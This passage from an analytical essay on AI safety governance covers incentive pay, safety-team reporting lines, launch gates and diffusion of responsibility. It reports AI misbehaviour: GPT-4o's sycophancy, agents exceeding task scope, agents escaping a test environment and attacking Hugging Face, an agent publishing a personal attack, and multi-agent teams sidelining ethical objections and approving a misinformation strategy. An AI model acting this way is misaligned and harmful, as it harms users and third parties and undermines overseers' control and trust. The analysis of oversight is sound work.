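The financial part of the bonus depends on published thresholds. Revenue, for example, had to reach $273.2 billion to trigger any payout and $290.6 billion to hit the target. The security part has no such thresholds. To justify the score, Microsoft cites the 34,000 engineers, unspecified "quantifiable progress" across the pillars, a new programme with European governments, talks with officials about threats, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. Most of these are activities, and several could have gone equally well in a year when hackers stole the company's email. The directors also consider Nadella's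 own evaluation of his and the company's performance.

The culture category, where he scored 155%, shows how much such a list can leave out. It includes Microsoft's meeting of interim sustainability targets on recycling servers, protecting land and providing clean water, but not the rise in the company's greenhouse gas emissions. AI safety appears only as the promotion of "responsible AI innovation" in policy work.

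For Microsoft's other top executives, operational performance determines half the bonus, and security is one of its three categories. Microsoft publishes only each executive's combined score for the three. If the categories counted equally, security would have accounted for about $417,000, or 1.8%, of chief financial officer Amy Hood's $23 million target pay.

Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million in the year to June 2026. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the fall to weaker revenue at Xbox, Microsoft's games business. His cash bonus still rose from $9.56 million to $10.3 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*. Under the 2025 formula, Xbox revenue growth determined ten times as much of his target pay as security did.

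### Security failures since 2024

In July 2025, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint Server, Microsoft software that customers run on their own machines to share documents. Microsoft had released a fix earlier that month, but it was incomplete and attackers got around it. The security company Eye Security counted more than 400 compromised systems, and the victims included the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

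In the same month, the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema told Microsoft about a flaw in Entra ID, which checks the identities of its cloud customers. He said an old interface failed to check which customer a token came from, which would have let him take control of almost any organisation's accounts. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. If an attacker had found it first, the result could have been far worse than the intrusions that prompted the initiative.

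These cases show the limits of what the initiative measures. Most of its 28 goals concern Microsoft's own accounts, networks and code, and Microsoft could meet nearly all of them while attackers reached its customers through software on the customers' own servers. The cases don't prove that the initiative failed, because a company with so many products will always have some flaws, and nobody knows how many more intrusions there would have been without it.

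The cases also show why annual bonuses suit security badly: weaknesses can surface after the year being rewarded. Both failures came to light in July 2025, just after the end of the year for which Nadella scored 140%, although the weaknesses were older. The delay was longer for the signing key. Microsoft stopped replacing keys in 2021, and the intrusion happened in 2023, long after any bonus for avoiding outages in 2021 would have been paid.

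Microsoft's policy lets it recover executives' incentive pay if it restates its accounts, or if an executive committed, knew about or deliberately ignored a serious legal or compliance violation. The policy probably would not cover a lawful but careless decision to leave an old key in service.

No one can isolate the effect of the pay link, because Microsoft introduced it alongside the weekly reviews, the deputies and a huge reassignment of engineers, with no comparison group. Little of Nadella's pay was at stake, so the reassigned engineers and the public embarrassment probably had more effect. The pay link may still have helped, since a leadership team that knows the board will score its security work has to put security on its agenda.

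### Other AI developers

Microsoft has its security category, but no other large AI developer, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, is publicly known to tie a stated share of pay, or promotion, to safety results. Microsoft has no documented bonus for the behaviour of its AI models, such as their rate of harmful answers. Managers at all these companies may well consider safety in performance reviews, but outsiders can't see how often they do or whether it affects pay.

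The nearest precedent comes from social media. In early 2019 Facebook, now Meta, made progress on "major social issues" part of its formula for employee bonuses, when critics were blaming it for election interference and hate speech. The company had about 36,000 employees and judged its own progress. Holmström's arithmetic applies almost exactly, because an engineer who removed a dangerous feature would have received a tiny share of any reward for the improvement, while the loss of users would have shown up in her own team's numbers.

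Many employees of AI developers also own shares or stock options in the company. These gain value as the company grows, so even staff without a growth bonus have a strong financial interest in growth. A small safety bonus has to compete with this interest and the rest of their pay.

### Setting Nair's bonus

Under Priya Nair's assignment at the invented company, a breach counts in her annual review, but the assignment doesn't specify how much. Suppose her target pay is $400,000, divided in the same proportions as Nadella's. Safety would then account for $5,000, and revenue, profit and growth for about $368,000. If switching off file upload for a month lowered that $368,000 by 2%, she would lose about $7,400, so she would earn more by leaving the feature on and giving up her whole safety bonus.

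The company could raise the safety bonus to $40,000, but then her income would depend heavily on a count that varies by chance, and she would have more reason to discourage people from reporting harmful answers. It would be cheaper to stop penalizing her for turning file upload off. When she does so for safety reasons, the company can calculate her growth result as though people had kept using the feature at the previous month's rate. She then loses nothing by acting early, and the company doesn't need a perfect measure of safety to give her the right incentive.

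This adjustment wouldn't stop her from neglecting a slow problem like the old signing key. To discourage that, the company could hold back a quarter of her financial rewards for three years and release the money only if a review finds no serious failure that she knew about and left alone. Reviewers should judge what she knew and did at the time, since taking the money after every failure would also punish her for bad luck. They would need records from the time of the decision, including any warnings she received and her reasons for rejecting them.

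## Where safety staff report and who can stop a launch

Many of the warnings Priya Nair receives will come from safety staff. Whether she has to act on them depends on whom those staff report to and whether any of them can stop a launch.

AI developers have organised safety work in three ways. The first is a central safety team with its own executive, separate from product and research. The second is to embed safety staff in a product or research team, where they report to its head. The third is to have no dedicated team, so every engineer is supposed to look after safety as part of the job. The table shows how the invented company would handle a new version of file upload under each arrangement.

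| Arrangement | Who sets the target | Who does the work | Who can refuse approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | The head of central safety, with the chief executive's backing | Central staff run the tests, and Nair's engineers make the fixes | The head of central safety, if the chief executive has given her that power |
| Embedded staff | Nair, on her specialists' advice | Safety specialists and other engineers in Nair's team | Nair, who also wants the launch |
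| No dedicated team | The chief executive, if anyone | Whichever engineer notices a problem | The chief executive |

Real companies often combine them. Microsoft's deputy security chiefs, for example, work alongside the engineering divisions but also belong to a central council.

### The case for each arrangement

The head of central safety loses nothing by saying no to Nair, as long as her own pay doesn't depend on growth. Her team also sees every product, so it can notice when a trick reported in the chat app also works in the companion app. Few people know enough to test a model for dangers such as biological weapons, so it makes sense to keep those people on one team.

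The drawback is that a central team can become a bottleneck. Suppose central safety needs an average of three working days per review, and requests arrive at random. If a request arrives every six days on average, the team is busy half the time. A standard queueing formula (the average review time divided by the share of time the team is free) then gives an average of six days from request to result. With a request every four days, the average is 12 days, and with one every three and a third days, it is 30. An 80% increase in requests therefore makes the delay five times as long, and product managers will start asking for exemptions.

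An embedded specialist would hear about the new file upload while Nair's engineers were still designing it. She could ask for a limit on document length on the first day, when adding it would take an afternoon. A central reviewer who first saw the feature a week before launch could ask for the same limit, but by then the marketing staff might have promised customers 400-page uploads.

However, Nair also writes the specialist's performance review. A company can reduce this problem by seating the specialist with the product team while central safety sets her pay. Her limited view of other teams' work is harder to fix. If each team has its own specialist, none is likely to spot a trick that works only because of how file upload interacts with another team's filter.

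The case for having no safety team is stronger than it sounds. Engineers may check their work less carefully if they know someone else will check it, and a safety team without power can reassure outsiders without changing anything. If engineers are responsible for the safety of what they build, the people who decide how a product works also have to think about how it could hurt someone. Elon Musk made an argument like this for his company xAI in February 2026.

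### xAI without a safety team

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, had by then lost half of its 12 founders. One of them, Jimmy Ba, had led research and safety, according to Fortune (2026). Musk said that some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", as The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reported.

Two former employees gave The Verge a different account, and *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) quotes both anonymously. One said that xAI had let its safety team go and kept almost no safety review apart from basic filters for things like child sexual abuse material. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said. He also said that many decisions about what to ship were made in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. The other said that engineers put changes straight into the live product, and that for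 a long time no human reviewed them.

According to CryptoRank, Musk replied on X that "everyone's job is safety" and said Tesla and SpaceX make safe products without a large separate safety department. He also said such departments have no power and exist to calm outsiders.

His examples support his argument less than he suggests. SpaceX has a vice-president for build and flight reliability, and the US aviation regulator licenses its launches. Regulators can also make Tesla recall its cars. At both companies, people outside the product team can overrule it, whatever the company calls its departments. If the former employees are right, almost nobody except Musk could do that at xAI.

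Shared responsibility also works only if engineers can object without fear. The second former employee told The Verge, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that another former engineer, Devin Kim, is suing xAI. He alleges that he complained repeatedly to his supervisors about Grok's safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on the subject.

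This evidence is thin, since it comes from two unnamed people and a plaintiff, all of whom have left and may bear a grudge. But the organisation chart that Musk shared had four product areas and no safety team, and he defended that arrangement in his reply. People around the world also used Grok to undress others in photographs, a serious failure that was visible to outsiders. That fits the former employees' account, though nobody has shown that a safety team would have prevented it.

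The case also shows how little an outsider can learn from a published framework. Norman Mu, who led a safety team at xAI, listed the company's first risk management framework among the team's achievements in his farewell. A document like that can stay online, and keep the grade that Stelling and colleagues gave it, long after its writers have left.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has tried both central safety teams and integrating safety work with research. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, when its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Lawfare recounts.

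Lawfare concluded that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more closely with the rest of its research. By Leike's account, the Superalignment team couldn't get the chips it needed from the rest of the company, even though it was a central team with famous leaders and a public promise of resources. It was a research team and had no power to block a launch until it got them.

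Later that year OpenAI set up a small team called Mission Alignment under Joshua Achiam. Gizmodo describes it as the apparent successor to Superalignment, but OpenAI said its role was to help staff and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI closed the team in February 2026 and made Achiam "chief futurist". He resigned in July.

OpenAI moved its safety teams into its research organisation. On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that the teams would answer to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain took over his job on an interim basis. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the reorganisation as the second such move in less than two years.

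Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a familiar reason for embedding safety staff. He wanted safety work to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. In a memo to staff, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at much shorter intervals, and that "as a result, we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before."

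Chen's diagnosis is plausible. As the queue at the invented company shows, a separate safety team falls behind if releases come faster and reviews take as long as before. Bringing its members into research could let them raise problems before a review is due, but it doesn't shorten the tests. The memo also leaves open whether OpenAI would slow a release when safety staff couldn't keep up.

The new reporting line also runs through people with other priorities. According to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Glaese reports to Chen, so the executive in charge of building new models also manages the people who may want to delay them. This reporting line alone would not fit the EU Code's standard arrangement, which separates monitoring from research, but OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to someone outside that line.

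### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

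The two sides agree on much of what changed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that separate leaders are now responsible for the risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-improving AI. OpenAI says they all report to Jain, whom it now calls its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, the head of preparedness OpenAI hired earlier in the year was still in the job in July.

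Separate leaders may improve accountability. If a model turns out to be better at hacking than OpenAI had judged, there is now one person to ask. The original article in The Next Web complained that no single team had a complete view of the risks any more. That matters most where the risks overlap, for instance if a model that speeds up AI research also makes its successors better at hacking. Jain is the obvious person to take responsibility for those overlaps, provided she has staff to work on them who aren't already committed to one of the three areas.

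Turnover among owners is a more basic problem. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, OpenAI lost its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, in August after less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Agarwal had also chaired OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. These departures don't show that OpenAI ignored anyone. But if Nair left the invented company in June, her successor could say in September that the limit on file upload was Nair's idea. The company would need a written handover in which the new owner accepts the limit, the open warnings and the consequences.

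### How a launch gate works

At a launch gate, a model or feature can't proceed until someone with the authority to do so states approval. Suppose Nair wants to let users upload documents of 400 pages. A gate at the invented company could work like this:

1. Nair's engineers and the post-training team assemble the evidence. They run a fixed set of hostile files through the finished product and count harmful answers in a trial with 2% of users.
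2. Central safety checks the counts, adds tests of its own and recommends a launch, a delay or a launch with limits.
3. Nair and the head of central safety decide, and the launch needs both signatures.
4. Only the chief executive can overrule a refusal. She must give her reasons in writing, and the board sees them at its next meeting.

The default when nobody acts matters as much as who signs. If the central safety team runs out of time to review a feature, the feature waits. Many companies use a weaker rule, under which a launch goes ahead unless someone objects by a set date, so a feature can launch because an overworked reviewer never read the request.

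Requiring two signatures stops more dangerous launches but delays more safe ones. Suppose each signatory wrongly approves 20% of dangerous launches and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones. If they judge independently, both will approve 4% of dangerous launches, and at least one will refuse 19% of safe ones. If they read the same report and trust the same tests, their judgments are not independent, and the share of dangerous launches that both approve could rise to as much as 20%. That is a good reason for central safety to run some tests that Nair's team hasn't seen.

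Anthropic's policy requires two people to approve a deployment. OpenAI leaves the decision to its leadership, although since September 2024 a board committee has had the power to delay a release. At both companies, the decision depends on what the people making it accept as evidence.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it praised users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or upset. It endorsed users' bad ideas, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

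*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which the company published that May, describes what went wrong. The update looked good in automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the reactions of a small group of users in a trial suggested that they liked it. But some of the expert testers who talk to a model before release said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy.

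OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's unease. It went with the numbers and later called this "the wrong call".

The user trial was poor evidence of whether the update was sycophantic, because people like being flattered. Suppose that 1 update in 20 makes a model sycophantic, and that 90% of sycophantic updates and 80% of sound ones do well in user trials. Expert testers have doubts about 60% of sycophantic updates and 10% of sound ones, whatever the trial shows. After a good trial, the chance that the update is sycophantic is 5.6%, up from 5%. If the testers also have doubts, it rises to 26%. If a bad launch does ten times as much damage as a two-week delay, the company should delay whenever the chance is above 10%. These figures are invented, but they show how a good tester's vague doubt can deserve more weight than the approval of thousands of users.

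The training had a similar flaw. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that it had probably weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI treats sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o, according to PPC Land. OpenAI described it as unintended. The difference matters in court, but a team rewarded for thumbs-up ratings will tend to build a sycophantic model even if nobody intends to.

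OpenAI then changed its grounds for blocking a launch. Behaviour problems, such as deception, made-up facts, unreliability and a bad "personality", would count as reasons to stop, even if they couldn't be measured precisely and the user trial looked good. The company also promised to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch.

OpenAI's correction was sensible and rare, since companies usually respond to a failure by adding another metric. But it changed what counts as evidence without giving the expert testers a veto. OpenAI writes that "we" decided to launch, so readers can't tell who dismissed the testers' doubts. A gate could address this by requiring a named person to answer every tester's objection in writing before launch.

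### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It made this decision because its researchers had raised security concerns, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The agent hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks, according to a link to earlier coverage in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

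In both cases, OpenAI's own people doubted a model before release. OpenAI launched the 2025 model anyway but held back the 2026 one, which shows that it can stop a launch when it wants to, even when doing so must have been expensive.

The comparison doesn't show that the new rule made the difference. An agent that exceeds its instructions leaves records that testers can count, so OpenAI's leaders may have had more than a feeling to act on this time. They were also under far more pressure. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had attacked other organisations and that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet. It had also paused training of its most advanced models. Releasing a model with the same fault would have been hard to defend.

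In the public accounts, "researchers" raised the concerns and "the company" made the decision. It would help to know who recommended the decision, who made it and whether anyone argued for a release. A better test of the launch gate would be a quiet month when a few testers are uneasy, but the metrics look good and a competitor has just launched a product.

### Warnings about testing at OpenAI

A launch gate protects people from released models, but not from models that escape during testing. In OpenAI's most serious known incident, in July 2026, agents running on experimental models broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

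The New York Times reported on 29 September that two employees had warned top executives months earlier. In emails the newspaper saw, they said OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. Others had asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and they too said the company dismissed their questions or acted too slowly.

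OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. The New York Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Reports like this are biased, because journalists look for old warnings after a disaster and don't usually write about the ones that came to nothing. If staff at a large company send executives 200 warnings a year, some will look prophetic whatever happens. But this warning was specific, and executives gave the schedule as their reason for carrying on, rather than saying that the monitoring was good enough. Some staff had already raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026).

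Outside researchers met similar resistance. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, replied that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The official reporting system failed in September, when another group's report on a serious bug sat untouched until a member of the group contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They responded well, and OpenAI fixed the bug.

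Employees told the newspaper that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, wasn't closely involved. According to PYMNTS, Brockman also took charge of the ChatGPT product business in July, after covering for its previous head since April. Much like Nair, he therefore had both a product to sell and a risk to manage. That can work if someone else has the standing to challenge him. The article doesn't identify the executives who answered the two employees, so it's unclear from the article whether Brockman's dual role affected the reply.

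The Hugging Face attack partly supports Chen's case for moving safety staff into research, since the danger arose there, long before any launch review. It also shows that being close to the work isn't enough, because the two employees knew about the gap in time and told the right people but had no way to stop the tests. I think a second gate would do more good at the invented company than another advisory group. Before anyone runs a model with its safeguards off, a named person outside the team that wants the results would have to confirm that the monitoring works.

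### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight while it tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. It blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

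The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also says that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models, though it builds them into the models it releases. If so, its protections were weakest during training and experimentation, which no launch gate covers.

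The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. A developer that looks harder for such cases will find more, so the number is of little use for comparing OpenAI with its competitors.

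Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. He told the Associated Press that since the attack, the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend significantly more on intervening when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

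His point about other developers has some force. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems, and Anthropic has a named officer with a say over deployments. Pressure to grow may explain part of what happened at OpenAI, but developers organised differently have evidently also found these models hard to contain.

No court has ruled on the claims. The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two OpenAI entities named in the suit would together owe $400,000 if it counted 80 losses of control, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how the company works. Such an order could matter more than the money, because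 it could give someone outside OpenAI the power to stop a dangerous test.

In the same week, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that they will get "deep access" to its models, monitoring systems and staff. METR, for instance, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The evaluators can therefore look at the stage where the Hugging Face attack began. Their announced role is to investigate and report, so OpenAI still decides whether to stop a training run or a launch.

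## How responsibility is lost between teams

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring had found a problem and knew whom to tell. Many problems are never reported because everyone who might raise them thinks another team is responsible. Researchers have described three causes, which need different remedies. The table shows how each might appear at the invented company after its chatbot gave a user the poison recipe from page 40.

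| Cause | At the invented company | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands: so many people contributed to a result that nobody can say whose fault it was | The board asks who let the recipe through, and five teams each show that they played a small part and met their target | Deciding in advance who answers for the result |
| Diffusion of responsibility: people who see a problem do less about it because others could act | Thirty engineers read about the trick in a shared chat, and each assumes that someone else has reported it | Sending the warning to one named person |
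| An unassigned interface: the problem lies where two teams' work meets, and neither has the job of looking there | Nobody tests whether the filter catches answers drawn from long documents | Testing the finished product and giving the interface an owner |

In November, most of the damage came from the interface that no team had been assigned to. Telling every engineer to be more vigilant wouldn't have helped much, because only the security team had heard of the trick. The board could reserve part of its risk budget for failures of this kind.

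### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson judged officials individually, asking whether each person's act or omission contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He rejected two common alternatives, which were to blame whoever holds the highest office, even though that person may have known nothing, and to blame everyone, which leaves nobody in particular obliged to change.

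By that test, a security engineer who had read the report of the trick and left it for four days would bear more blame than anyone in pre-training. But someone can be accountable without being to blame. The chief executive can answer to the board for the harm rate, and bear the consequences, without having done anything wrong. A company can therefore name an owner in advance even if it could never divide the blame fairly afterwards. According to *What's my role?* (2024), Thompson also proposed adding bodies with oversight duties and giving conflicting responsibilities to different bodies. The EU Code similarly keeps the executive who monitors risk out of product development.

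In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. She added three other barriers to accountability, which Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) summarise in *No One to Blame*. First, people attribute harm to bugs, as if nobody could have prevented them. Second, they blame a convenient target. Saying "the model hallucinated" is an example of both. Third, companies claim the benefits of a system while disclaiming responsibility for what it does.

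Nguyen and colleagues argue that accountability is impossible in some arrangements because the only identifiable actor is an AI system, which can't bear consequences. In one of their cases, an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent.

Their argument is stronger for anonymous agents on the internet than for a company's own teams. They accept that accountability can become possible if the arrangement changes, and a chief executive can change who owns a risk in an afternoon. If she does it badly, she may leave someone with what Nguyen and colleagues call "nominal responsibility", where a person is responsible on paper but has no authority to intervene. Priya Nair would be in that position without her switch.

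### The bystander experiments

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested diffusion of responsibility in an experiment published in 1968. Each student sat alone in a room and talked to others over an intercom. One of the voices, actually a recording, then seemed to have a seizure and begged for help. Darley and Latané varied how many other people each student believed were listening, and the students couldn't see or hear how anyone else was reacting.

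The last column of the table was calculated rather than observed. It gives the chance that at least one person would seek help if a real group of that size behaved like the students and each member decided independently.

| Who the student thought could help | Students who sought help before the seizure ended | Chance that at least one person would |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | 85% | 85% |
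| The student and one other | 62% | 86% |
| The student and four others | 31% | 84% |

Each person became far less likely to act as the group grew, but the victim's chance of getting help hardly changed. Four extra bystanders may even have left a victim who needed help quickly worse off, because students who believed that four others were listening took about three times as long to respond as those who thought they were alone.

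The largest group had only 13 students, so the 31% was four people. Later work has confirmed the effect but found limits to it. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined experiments on more than 7,000 people and found that the presence of others made people less likely to help on average, but that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In 2020 Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and this was more likely when more people were present.

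A flaw in a chatbot is usually harder to recognize than a street fight. The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off saw no victim and no clear emergency, so the older laboratory result may be the better guide to their situation. But unlike the strangers on the intercom, engineers have a common employer, who can assign one of them to investigate the next strange result. That would put the engineer in the position of the student who thought she was alone.

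### Where two teams' work meets

A problem outside everyone's job can go unaddressed even when nobody is at fault or afraid to raise it. In interviews that David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus published in 2023, engineers described AI as a chain of separate modules. They tended to accept responsibility only for the parts they directly controlled, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The engineers were following the same controllability rule that accountants use, although nobody had written it down for them.

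The rule doesn't cover the connections between modules. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, argues that the most serious failures that no team owns occur when one team treats another team's estimate as a fact. Suppose the invented company's post-training team builds a tool that rates an uploaded file as 70% likely to be harmless. The product team's code needs a yes or a no, so it records "harmless". The product team therefore doesn't know about the 30% chance that the file is harmful, and treats it as harmless although the post-training team never claimed that it was.

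Iyer's real example is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that averaged people's income over time, treated the averages as what they had earned each fortnight, and raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. The scheme used arithmetic rather than a trained model, but the failure at the boundary was the same. Iyer recommends that managers assign owners to the boundaries between teams as well as to components, and give those owners the authority to undo actions another team has already taken based on a bad output.

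That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Iyer scored imaginary teams against a list of failures and didn't observe real teams. The main result also depends on the assumption that teams building AI agents have no named owners for these boundaries. Interviews with people who build and use AI give some reason to believe that assumption.

### What practitioners say about ownership

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents on different product teams. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks that came from another team's components or seemed to fall outside their role. One said "I'm the tech guy" and called regulatory matters "not really my concern". Another developer's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw. The team that owned the tool had other priorities, so the developer's team had to work around the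 flaw.

Eight of the 35 developers said it was unclear who was responsible for what an agent did. One product combined agents from several teams, which made it hard to work out which team's part had failed. The developers also disagreed about whether users were responsible. One said an office worker was to blame if the tool didn't work well, while another didn't want anyone to lose their job over an agent's mistake.

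Workload makes the problem worse. Twenty-two of the developers said that reducing risks added to their engineering work, so few teams are likely to volunteer to take on a risk that no one owns.

Ownership remained unclear even though IBM had an AI ethics board and governance software at the time, and everyone in the study had already worked on the risks of agents. But the study covered only one company, and Lee and colleagues asked developers for their views without measuring how often a disputed risk caused harm.

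Ownership looks even less certain among people who work further from the code. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, in jobs such as cyber security, data analysis and marketing. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Some said that departments wanted another department to own AI compliance, because the paperwork distracted them from their main goals. Non-technical staff tended to see accountability as a matter for the supplier or the compliance department. Three interviewees mentioned new AI councils or steering committees, which can bring departments together but can also become another group in which no particular person has to act. The sample included no machine-learning engineers, so the findings apply more to companies that use AI than to those that develop it.

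Written rules may never reach the people who build AI systems. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a study that set out to improve a technology organisation's templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI (RAI). The researchers found a more pressing problem, which was that practitioners felt disconnected from these processes and resisted them. In 27 interviews with AI professionals, Nguyen and colleagues marked 20 passages about people who didn't know the relevant guidelines or had no contact with them. The academic papers they reviewed contained no such passages, perhaps because people who write about standards tend to assume that engineers have read them.

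These are small studies of what people say about their work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng and Balayn, 2026) reviews 161 more studies from the wider literature and also reports limited training and uneven support from employers. None of this research can show how much safer a product would be if one person owned its risks, because no company builds the same product twice, once with one person responsible for the risks and once with a team responsible.

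### One AI agent against a team

Researchers can use AI agents to compare individuals with teams. They can give the same task many times to one copy of a model and to a team of copies, all of which have the same skills and training.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 12 tasks they wrote, in which profit conflicted with ethics. Ten asked for consulting proposals and drew on real cases in which US agencies had punished companies. One of these asked how a regional bank could increase its profits, and was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, a lender that had done so through discriminatory loans. The other two were software projects.

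On average, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, the teams' ethics score was 0.48 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more requests, which raised their scores, but 78% of the gap remained without the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them also judged the teams' work less ethical.

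The transcripts show how this happened. A manager agent split the work into pieces, and ethical limits that it didn't write into a piece tended to disappear. For example, an agent asked only for financial projections produced only those. When other agents raised ethical concerns by email, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped including them in the conversation. In one run of a task to build a news recommender, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced version itself but approved the strategy without comment. Shen and colleagues write that a reviewer can create "the appearance of oversight without its substance".

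The finding doesn't hold for every model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in the consulting tasks and in one of the software projects, but stayed the same size in the news recommender. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap.

### The sepsis experiment

Some of the same researchers then looked for the cause. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked agents to build a program that reads hospital records and decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 records to learn from, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 others, including 28 sepsis cases.

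Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. A missed case was fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals. To meet the safety goal, it would have to catch 27 of the 28 cases and so treat at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost across all 100 patients to at least $1,445. To stay within $1,000, it could treat at most 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases.

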